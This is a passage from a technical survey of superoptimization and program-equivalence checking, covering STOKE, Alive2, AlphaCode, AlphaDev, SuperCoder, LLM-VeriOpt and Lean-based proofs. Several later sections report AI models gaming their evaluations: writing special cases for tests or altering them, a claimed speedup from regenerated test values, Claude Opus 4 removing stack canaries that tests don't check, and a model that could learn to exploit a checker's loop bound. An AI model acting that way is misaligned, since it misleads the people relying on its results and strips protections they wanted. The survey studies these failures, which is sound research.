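A rewrite that is wrong on some inputs can still be useful if those inputs never occur. Sharma (2015) observes in *Conditionally correct superoptimization* that compilers and superoptimizers often lack the information about a program's inputs needed to produce the fastest code. For example, the programmer may know that two arrays never overlap, but the compiler has to allow for overlap. A conditionally correct rewrite is equivalent to the original code whenever a stated condition on the inputs holds.

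SAXPY, which replaces each y[i] with a × x[i] + y[i], needs such a condition if the rewrite handles four elements at a time. Suppose a is 1, memory holds five 1s, and y starts one element after x, so the arrays overlap. The target handles one element at a time, and each result feeds into the next, so memory ends up holding 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A rewrite that loads all eight values before storing any results leaves 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 instead. The two programs agree if the arrays don't overlap.

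It is hard to find a useful condition and prove that it guarantees the target and rewrite agree, especially for code with loops. To find a condition, Sharma's method runs the target on its tests and collects facts that hold in every run, such as "the arrays don't overlap" or "the length is a multiple of 4". It then uses a solver and static analysis to try to prove that the target and rewrite agree on every input with those properties, including inputs not in the tests.

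Poor tests do less harm here than in ordinary testing. If every test happened to place y exactly 64 bytes after x, the tool might infer that spacing as its condition. The proof would still be valid, but the rewrite would be useless to nearly every caller.

The proof doesn't cover calls that break the condition. With the overlapping arrays above, the program leaves 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 in memory without crashing or giving a warning. One remedy is a short check at the start of the routine that compares the two addresses and runs the original code if the arrays overlap. This adds a few instructions per call and works only for conditions that are quick to test. Otherwise, the condition has to be documented, and callers have to read the documentation.

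Ordinary compilers also rely on conditions that they don't check. In *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations*, Dahiya and Bansal give a C function that adds the positive entries of a 144-element array `g` to a global variable, `sum`. GCC keeps the running total in a register and writes it to `sum` only at the end. Reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour in C, which means the language places no requirement on what happens. GCC may therefore assume that the loop never reads `sum` through the array pointer.

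If sum sits in memory directly after g and a caller asks for 145 elements, the last pass reads sum itself. If sum starts at 0 and the entries of g add up to 10, the unoptimized code reads 10 there and doubles the total to 20, while GCC's code reads the old 0 and returns 10. Both results are allowed because the caller broke the rule. Dahiya and Bansal built such rules into their equivalence checker as conditions, and its success rate rose by between 15% and 52%.

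### Loops

A solver can't directly examine a loop that may run any number of times. The simplest workaround is to check the loop only up to a fixed number of passes, as do Sketch and the public release of STOKE, which defaults to 2.

For the bit-counting loop in StanfordPL's tutorial, a bound of 2 covers roughly the inputs 0 to 3. The formula "x minus half of x, rounding the half down" gives the correct counts for those inputs: 0, 1, 1 and 2. For 4 it gives 2 instead of 1. A check with the default bound would accept this formula as a replacement for the loop, although it is wrong on nearly every larger number.

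To cover any number of passes, a checker can use induction. It needs a simulation relation, which states how the variables of the two programs correspond at matching points in their code. Consider a target that clears the first n elements of an array by counting i from 0 while i is less than n. The rewrite moves a pointer p along the array, four bytes at a time, until it reaches the address just past the last element. At the top of each pass, p should equal the array's address plus 4i. The solver then has three facts to prove:

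- The relation holds when the loops start.
- If it holds before a pass, it holds after it, and both loops make the same choice about whether to continue.
- If it holds when the loops end, the outputs are equal.

The second of these fails for the rewrite as described. If n is −1, the target does nothing, but the rewrite's pointer starts above its end address and moves away from it, clearing memory until the program crashes. Tests with n between 0 and 100 never reveal this. GCC makes a similar change to the loop test in Dahiya and Bansal's example, but first checks that n is greater than 0.

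Checking a simulation relation is much easier than finding one. *Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013) describes DDEC, a tool that looks for the relation in test runs. It executes both programs, records the values of their variables at matching points, and looks for equations that fit. With an array at address 1,000, it would record i = 0, 1, 2 beside p = 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, which fit p = 1,000 + 4i. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the equations form a simulation relation.

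Here too, weak tests can make the tool reject a correct rewrite but not accept a wrong one. If every test had only one element, the test runs would contain only i = 0 and p = 1,000, and DDEC might infer that i is always 0. The solver would refute that at the second step, and the proof would fail. StanfordPL warns that the version of this check in the public release "isn't very robust" and asks users to report pairs that should pass but don't.

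A failed proof, however, gives the search no direction, because it doesn't show whether the rewrite is wrong or the guessed relation is poor. *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (Churchill, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a bounded check during the search to supply counterexamples, then a sound check to decide whether to accept the result. Native Client was a system in the Chrome browser that ran untrusted machine code safely by restricting the instructions it could contain, which made the code slower.

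Churchill and colleagues optimized 13 string functions from the C library this way and report an average speedup of 25% over the versions Google shipped. The speedup doesn't show how often the sound check rejected a rewrite that the bounded check had passed, which one would need to know to judge how much bounded checking misses in practice.

A checker inside a compiler may have no test runs to learn from, so Dahiya and Bansal build the relation by analysing the code alone. They compared unoptimized programs from a standard benchmark suite with versions optimized by four compilers. Their tool proved 76% of the pairs equivalent at the O2 optimization level and 72% at the more aggressive O3. Most of the failures are probably correct optimizations that the tool couldn't prove, since no checker can settle every case. Dahiya and Bansal argue that a superoptimizer should accept these failures, because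 a false alarm only means a missed optimization, while a false proof produces a wrong program.

Their definition of equivalence doesn't cover programs that never finish, exceptions, interrupts or concurrency. Schaap's infinite loop is an error of nontermination. Their method would probably still reject that rewrite, because it also requires the two loops to continue under equivalent conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee rejection.

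Their method also can't handle rewrites that change the order of the work, such as processing a large table in blocks. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) presented a more flexible version of the data-driven approach. The new method lines up recorded runs of the two programs according to the values they compute, builds a single program that performs both in step, and proves properties of the combined program. Churchill and colleagues used it to verify a hand-optimized version of strlen, the C function that measures the length of a string. The optimized code examines a block of characters at a time, so one pass of its loop corresponds to many passes of the simple loop.

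### Learning what the instructions do

These proofs all depend on formulas that describe the processor's instructions, and people write those formulas by hand from long manuals. *Stratified synthesis* used STOKE to produce such formulas automatically, with the real processor as the reference.

To find a formula for a new instruction, the tool runs it on test inputs and records the results. STOKE then searches for a program that gives the same results using only instructions that already have formulas. That program's formula becomes the new instruction's formula, and the new instruction can then help find formulas for harder ones. According to Shape of Code's *Learning a cpu's instruction set* (2018), the process started from 51 instructions and 11 templates and learned formulas for about 1,795 of a possible 3,683.

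The processor can run an instruction but doesn't provide a formula for it, so a solver has nothing to compare the first program with. That program might pass the tests and still be wrong. For example, suppose the instruction counts the zeros before the highest 1 in a 64-bit word. Subtracting the position of the highest 1 from 63 gives the right answer for every number except 0, which has no highest 1, so a program that does this passes if the tests omit 0.

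To catch wrong programs, the tool repeats its search to collect several programs for the same instruction, then uses the solver to check whether they agree on all inputs. If they don't, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and running the real instruction on that input shows which program is wrong. Heule, Schkufza and colleagues, who ran the project, give the totals in their slides.

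| Outcome of comparing a new program with earlier ones | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 6,669 | 94.3% |
| Placed in a new class, because the solver couldn't prove it equal to any earlier program | 356 | 5.0% |
| Remainder, presumably refuted by a counterexample | 50 | 0.7% |
| All decisions | 7,075 | 100% |

The solver contradicted about one decision in 140 and reached no conclusion on about one in 20. These rates apply to single instructions with many tests, where errors should be rarer than in whole routines.

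Agreement between two programs is good evidence only if separate searches tend to make different mistakes. Schaap's signum results suggest that they often make the same one. Four of the five rewrites returned 1 for zero, so two chosen at random would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing all five would have exposed the error, because the fifth returned −1. Collecting more programs per instruction therefore improves the check, but it cannot catch a mistake that every search makes.

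*Stratified synthesis* compared its learned formulas with handwritten ones where those existed. The two were equivalent for all but 50 instructions, and in all 50 the handwritten formula was wrong. A validator using those handwritten formulas could have accepted wrong rewrites or rejected correct ones. The learned formulas weren't perfect either. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) used them as the starting point for a fuller description of x86-64 and made several corrections, some to improve soundness.

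Heule and colleagues give several reasons why the tool failed on the remaining instructions. Some needed operations missing from the starting set, and for others the shortest known program was too long for the search to reach. Some produce a single bit of output, so STOKE's cost function provides too little information to guide the search.

### Checkers for compiler code

LLVM, the framework behind Clang and many other compilers, translates programs into an intermediate language and optimizes them there. Several superoptimizers work on this language instead of machine code. Its instructions can carry promises about their inputs, which creates a hazard that no amount of testing can reveal.

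An addition, for example, can carry a flag stating that its signed result will never overflow. If it does overflow, the compiler may treat the result as any value. Suppose a rewrite adds this flag to a plain x + 1. The processor executes the same instruction either way, so the rewrite passes a test on all 2³² inputs. But a later optimization may rely on the flag to replace the comparison x + 1 > x with "true". For x = 2³¹ − 1, the original sum wraps round to a negative number and the comparison is false, so the rewrite is wrong even though its compiled form, run alone, gives the right answer on every input.

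A checker for this language therefore determines whether the rewrite does only what the target's rules allow. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015) presents a language for stating LLVM optimizations and a tool that proves each one correct or returns a counterexample. Its developers translated more than 300 existing LLVM optimizations into Alive and found that eight were wrong. People wrote those eight by hand, so a superoptimizer's error rate should be compared with the few per cent found in this sample of a production compiler's rules, not with zero.

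Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM that appeared in 2017, avoids loops by working only on small, loop-free pieces of integer code. If a piece comes from inside a loop, Souper treats the values from earlier iterations as unknown inputs. The proof then covers every case that can arise and some that can't, so Souper misses some optimizations, but this treatment doesn't make it accept wrong ones. Souper doesn't handle memory or floating-point operations.

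Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues described in 2021, compares whole functions before and after optimization. Its check is bounded in the same way as Sketch's, so it can miss an error that appears only on a later pass of a loop. It also limits memory and solver time. Its designers chose these limits to make an automatic bug finder that raises few false alarms. It found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own test suite. The work also led to eight corrections to the document that defines LLVM's language, and a proof made before such a correction may have established the wrong property.

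When a checker reaches its limit without finding an error, a bug finder can report nothing, and the code is no worse than before. A superoptimizer that accepts a rewrite on the same result could put wrong code into the compiled program. Minotaur, a 2024 superoptimizer for LLVM's vector code, uses Alive2 as its checker and reduces this risk by extracting pieces without loops, where the loop bound has no effect. Tools that pair a checker with a language model face the same risk when the model rewrites a function with a loop. If the bound cuts off any possible run, the tool has to treat the result as "unknown", because otherwise it is accepting code based on a test rather than a proof.

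## Neural networks as the search procedure

A language model can replace STOKE's random edits, or an enumerator's ordered list, as the source of candidate programs. A synthesis tool asks the model for many programs, runs each on the tests and keeps those that pass. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaCode did this on a large scale for programming competitions. The model wrote up to a million programs per problem, and the few example tests in the problem statement eliminated about 99% of them. AlphaCode then ran the remaining programs on new inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten per problem.

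Older tools worked in much the same way. The example tests serve the same purpose as Massalin's hand-chosen inputs, and grouping programs by their outputs resembles what LENS does with partial programs. The main difference is the kind of wrong program the search produces.

### Human mistakes instead of random ones

Random edits mostly produce nonsense programs that almost any test rejects. A language model learns from code that people wrote, so it tends to make the mistakes that people make. Asked to average two unsigned 32-bit integers, it may well write (x + y)/2, as many programmers do, which fails only when the sum overflows. People who write tests by hand tend to overlook overflow too, so they choose small numbers and miss the error. A model therefore produces fewer wrong candidates than a random search, but each wrong candidate is more likely to pass tests that people write.

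Samples from one model also share mistakes. If 30 of 100 samples contain the overflow error, those 30 give the same output on every input. A tool that returns a program from the largest group with matching outputs will return one of those 30 if fewer than 30 of the other samples are correct.

The Occam bound looks slightly better for language models. If the model writes 1,000 programs without seeing the tests, k is 1,000, however many programs it could have written. Excluding every candidate with an error above 1% then takes about 1,000 random tests, compared with 2,400 for a space of a billion functions. But benchmark problems rarely have that many tests, and people seldom draw tests at random from the inputs that matter.

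### More tests and more samples

AlphaCode's developers inspected programs that had passed about 12 tests per problem and found that 62% were wrong. They then made more tests by altering existing inputs, keeping an altered input only if known correct programs agreed on the output. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell to 4%.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used their tool, EvalPlus, to increase the number of tests about 80-fold for HumanEval, a popular set of 164 small Python problems. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

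In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) varied the number of attempts a model made at each problem. On a set of real software bugs, the share with at least one attempt that passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. This measure counts spurious programs as successes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct programs.

A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and on these each sample has a 50% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being spurious. On the other half, each sample has a 0.05% chance of being correct and the same 1% chance of being spurious. The tool returns the first program that passes.

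| Samples per problem | Problems with a passing program | Problems answered correctly | Share of returned programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 55% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 83% | 51% | 39% |

Drawing more samples yields passing programs for more problems, but the ratio of spurious to correct programs on any one problem stays the same. The problems that need many samples to get a passing program are those on which correct programs are rare. Going from 10 samples to 100 looks like a large improvement if one counts passing programs, but almost all of the additional ones are spurious.

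The closest real measurement comes from *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to vectorize 149 small loops, rewriting each one to process eight array elements at a time. They ran the original and rewritten loops on arrays of random values and compared the outputs. With one sample per loop, 72 loops had a rewrite that passed. The number rose to 107 with 10 samples and 125 with 100.

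They then checked the 125 loops with Alive2, using two further techniques to simplify the queries it could not settle. This proved 57 vectorizations correct, refuted 37 and left 31 undecided, so 39% of the 94 settled cases were wrong. The checks covered only the result of 100 samples, so they don't show whether the wrong versions were concentrated among the 53 loops that had needed more than one sample, as the calculation above would predict.

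One of the refuted loops reads an element of the array c only when the matching element of b is not positive. GPT-4's version loads eight elements of c on every pass and discards those it doesn't need. This gives the right answer whenever c is as long as the other arrays, as it would be in almost any test. But a caller who knows that b is always positive may pass a shorter c, and GPT-4's version then reads past the end of c.

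Even the 57 proofs are limited by Alive2's bound on loops, and they assume that the arrays don't overlap and that the number of elements is a multiple of the vector width. One program that Taneja and colleagues describe as proved multiplies successive elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. As printed, it handles only complete groups of eight, so with ten elements it never writes the last two.

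Wrong programs are also accepted when the code is larger. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimization system had accepted. It also describes another project whose apparent sixfold speedup came from regenerating test values instead of storing them. Models sometimes write special cases for the tests or alter them, whereas a search like STOKE's finds a spurious program without trying to exploit the tests.

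### AlphaDev: where tests can be enough

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, uses a neural network but no language model. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. AlphaDev treats writing assembly code as a game in which each move adds one instruction. After each move, it runs the unfinished program on test sequences and compares the results with the sorted sequences. The network learns from a reward that rises as the outputs get closer to correct and falls as the program gets longer or slower. The reward is similar to STOKE's cost function, but AlphaDev's network learns which instructions are promising, while STOKE picks them at random.

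AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three values in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and one for sorting five values in 42 instructions, compared with 46. The developers of LLVM's C++ library adopted its routines. According to DeepMind, the new library code was up to 70% faster on very short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 elements.

AlphaDev removes the instruction at a point where the routine needs the smallest of three values A, B and C. Its version computes only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier step has ensured that B is at most C. Without that guarantee, A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1 would give 2 instead of 1, so a tool that checked this fragment by itself would have to reject it.

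Ye and colleagues list AlphaDev among the systems that check correctness with tests or by running two versions side by side. The 0-1 principle doesn't cover AlphaDev's code, but for a sorting routine that only compares and copies its inputs, passing one test for each possible order, including ties, proves it correct. Three values have 13 such orders, four have 75 and five have 541. A routine that accepts any list of one to five values therefore needs 633 tests, if it uses the length only to choose between branches.

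AlphaDev also found code for decoding integers stored in a varying number of bytes. That code does arithmetic on its inputs, so its behaviour depends on more than their order, and a few hundred tests wouldn't be enough to show that it is correct.

### SuperCoder: fast code with nine tests

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applied language models to the task STOKE was built for, but on much longer programs. The model receives a C program and the assembly GCC produces at its highest standard optimization level, and writes a faster version. The programs average 130 lines of assembly and include loops.

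The programs come from programming competitions, and Wei and colleagues collected the expected outputs by running each original program, as other superoptimizers do.

Wei and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 7,872 programs. The reward was zero if a rewrite failed any test, and otherwise it was the speedup. STOKE gives partial credit because its search starts from random instructions and needs guidance toward correct code. This model starts from working code, and before reinforcement learning its rewrites passed all the tests for 61.4% of the programs. When Wei and colleagues tried a reward with partial credit, the average speedup was 1.38 times instead of 1.46.

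| Model, on 200 held-out programs | Passed all tests | Average speedup over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 |

If a rewrite fails a test or runs more slowly than GCC's code, the evaluation uses GCC's version instead, for a speedup of 1. When Wei and colleagues had SuperCoder write eight versions and kept the fastest one that passed, the average speedup rose to 1.93.

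Passing here means passing about nine tests. A rewrite that is wrong on one random input in ten would pass nine random tests 39% of the time. If the tests were random, the Occam bound for eight samples and nine tests would guarantee only that the error rate is below about 57%. The real error rate is probably far lower, because the model starts from correct code. But nobody has proved any of the passing rewrites equivalent to the original. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that existing equivalence checkers for assembly can't handle these programs' complex control flow.

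They point out that the tests run 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches. That coverage helps catch wrongly deleted code but is much less effective at catching errors that depend on particular values. In one example, Claude Opus 4 replaces a loop that counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with the single instruction popcnt, the same rewrite that STOKE found. The 32-bit form, which STOKE also sometimes returned, would reach the same coverage and pass any test on numbers that fit in 32 bits.

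Claude Opus 4's rewrites also show that a speed reward encourages removing protections that the tests don't check. Wei and colleagues took the best of eight samples for each program and found that, in roughly a quarter of the rewrites that passed, the model had removed the stack canary. This is a secret value that GCC places next to a function's local data and checks before the function returns. If an overlong input has overwritten it, the program stops before an attacker can take control. Well-formed test inputs never trigger the check, so removing it saves instructions without changing the output. Such an overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so one could argue that these rewrites are correct, but whoever compiled the program with canaries wanted the protection.

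The fallback rule can also make a model that attempts riskier rewrites look better. When Wei and colleagues added two worked examples to SuperCoder's instructions, its pass rate fell from 95.0% to 90.5%, while its average speedup rose from 1.46 to 1.59. Falling back protects against rewrites that fail the tests but not against wrong ones that pass, and a model that makes riskier changes probably produces more of those.

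### Training against a checker

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-VeriOpt* that finite tests overestimate correctness, so they use Alive2's verdict as the reward instead. Their three-billion-parameter model learns to imitate, and then improve on, the part of LLVM that simplifies short instruction sequences.

In the main stage of training, the reward is t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b, where t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the input, and m is 1 if it is identical to LLVM's own output. The last term, b, measures how much text the answer shares with LLVM's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like STOKE's count of wrong bits, b guides the search when every candidate is wrong. It can't raise an unproved answer above a proved one, because a well-formatted answer earns less than 2 without a proof and at least 2 with one. A later stage drops the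 comparison with LLVM and rewards speed, but only for proved answers.

Fang and colleagues tested the model on 4,386 functions.

| Alive2's result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, but only a copy of the input | 2,490 | 67 |
| Proved, and different from the input | 720 | 3,873 |
| Refuted | 185 | 237 |
| Not valid code | 927 | 132 |
| Undecided | 64 | 66 |

The printed counts for the trained model do not account for 11 functions. The untrained model had a success rate of 73.2%, but in most of its successes it returned the input unchanged. Copying the input is harmless and always passes an equivalence check.

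The number of refuted answers rose with training because the model attempted far more changes. Among the changed programs that Alive2 could prove correct or refute, the share refuted fell from 20% to 6%. When the check failed, the evaluation used the unoptimized code. Including those cases, the functions ran an estimated 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's own pass.

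A model trained on a checker's verdicts could in principle learn to produce errors the checker misses, just as a model trained on tests can learn to pass them with incorrect programs. Alive2 checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations, so a rewrite that fails only on a later iteration would earn full reward. The risk is probably small here, since most of these simplifications don't depend on how many times a loop runs, but it would grow if someone trained a model in the same way to restructure loops.

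Researchers disagree about whether models can use counterexamples. Slides from LLVM (2025) report that sending Alive2's counterexamples back to a language model did not work at all, and that simply telling the model to try again worked somewhat better. Their remedy is to combine the model with CEGIS. The tool blanks out the constants in the model's wrong answer and has a solver fill them in, as Sketch does, so the model only has to get the program's structure right. Fang and colleagues had more success by including Alive2's error messages in the training data, but it would take an ablation to tell how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the task.

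*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) trains a model to delay calculations until a program needs their results. Alive2 again checks every output, and the tool regenerates any that fail. The model produced correct optimizations more consistently than an untrained one but didn't outperform the conventional optimizer it had learned to imitate. Rejecting everything unproved favours cautious changes. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that compilers waste many of a model's optimizations because symbolic checking covers too few of them, and proposes that the compiler and the runtime system share the work of verification.

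### Rules that a compiler will apply everywhere

A model can also write rules for the compiler, where one mistake, like a wrong sequence in GCC, can affect many programs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn a single known rewrite into a general rule. One example replaces ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 with (x AND 94) XOR 53. Many rules fit this case, including "subtract 4 from the last constant", since 57 − 4 is 53. The right rule computes the new constant as (173 AND 94) XOR 57, and it works for any constants in those positions.

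This is programming by example with one example, except that Alive2 checks each rule the model proposes, and the model revises any rule that fails. The system generalized 90 of 102 rewrites, including 74 of the 81 that involve only integers. Hydra, a tool that enumerates possible rules, generalized 35 of those 81. This suggests that a model's guesses cover the useful part of a large search space better than enumeration does, while the same kind of check rejects incorrect rules from both.

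Coding agents that edit LLVM's source code face weaker checks, since a benchmark usually accepts a patch that passes the project's test suite. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 19 real requests for missing simplifications. They created variants of the existing tests, for example by changing constants to extreme values or swapping operators, and used Alive2 to check the patched compiler's output on them.

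One request was to replace "shift 4 right by x and keep the last bit" with "x equals 2". The human developer wrote one rule covering every power of two, and another covering numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all 1s. An agent's patch handled only powers of two, and only one of the two kinds of right shift. Such narrowness was one of the most common faults. The patch is still correct, because the compiler leaves the code it misses unchanged, but it fits the example in the request more closely than the developer intended. Agents also mishandled LLVM's rules about undefined behaviour, which can make a patch unsafe, and the existing tests rarely exposed either fault. None of the agents matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness.

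### Proofs that models write

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can judge, without a solver, whether two programs are equivalent. Its 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, include assembly pairs made with STOKE. The best of 17 models was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models tended to call programs different when their structure differed a lot, as it often does after a good optimization. Newer models would probably score higher, but their answers still would not be proofs.

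A model can contribute more by writing a proof that a small, trusted program then checks. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that uses Lean to check changes to LLVM code. Given a piece of code before and after a change, Trivet tries to prove the change correct and to refute it at the same time. For the proof, the system writes an outline, settles the routine cases itself and leaves the hard steps to the model. For the refutation, the model proposes a counterexample, and the system turns it into a formal proof that the change is wrong. The system returns Lean's error messages to the model until one attempt succeeds or time runs out.

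Trivet also accepts a proof only if the model has left the two programs and the theorem unchanged, no step uses Lean's placeholders for unproved claims, and the proof relies only on the standard axioms. A weak model can leave a case undecided, but it cannot get a wrong change accepted as long as the Lean description of LLVM's instructions is correct.

In a test on 148 changes, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones, including ten on which Alive2 had timed out. It refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones and left the other undecided. Trivet also proves some changes for integers of every width at once, and covers a restricted class of loops without Alive2's bound.

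Ye and colleagues ask an agent to write a faster version of an existing function and prove in Lean that both return the same result on every input. The existing function serves as the specification, as a target does in superoptimization, so nobody has to write a separate one. On 189 small functions, agents produced a faster, proved version for 156. One new version replaced an exponential-time search with a table of intermediate results, a change of algorithm far beyond what STOKE's small edits could reach. But the median speedup was only about 1.12×.

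A proof also makes it safe to show the agent the inputs on which its code will be timed. If the code only had to pass tests, the agent could store the answers to those inputs and compute nothing else. With a proof, seeing the inputs affects only which cases run fast. For example, the agent can write a special version for sorted lists, prove it correct for them, and add a check that sends every other list to the old code.

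To try this on real software, Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The agents then produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 usage scenarios. The average speedup across all 51 was about 12%. The proofs cover only the step from the old Lean code to the new Lean code. The translations were checked only by running them and the original applications on the same inputs and comparing the results, so the proofs would not catch a translation error that appears only on untested inputs. The speedups are measured against the Lean translation, which may be slower than the original. The method leaves out functions that read files or call outside code, because Lean has no definition of what they do.

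### Checking each answer instead of the program

For some tasks, users can run a program that nobody has proved correct, however unusual its design, because they can check each answer. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) chose one such task, SAT solving, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. If the solver returns an assignment, a checker substitutes it into the formula. If the solver reports that none exists, it must also write out a proof, and a small program that others have formally verified checks the proof.

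Coding agents wrote a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. Many of these solvers don't use the usual algorithms. One recognizes formulas that describe placing rooks on a chessboard and shows by counting that the rooks can't fit. A search that required correct behaviour on every formula would have ruled out a solver that works on only one family.

Green and colleagues gave the agent 80% of each family's formulas and kept the rest for evaluation. A solver can still pass every one of these formulas and fail on a new one, so spurious programs are possible. If a solver gives a wrong answer, the checker rejects it, so the user loses time but doesn't receive a false result. The specialist solvers were on average 12 times as fast as the best of four earlier competition winners when their answers weren't checked, and five times as fast when they were.

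The approach works only when checking an answer takes much less computation than producing it, which rules out most of the code that superoptimizers work on. Checking the result of max(x, y) takes more comparisons than computing it, and the obvious way to check the result of a fast multiplication routine is to multiply again with the slow routine.
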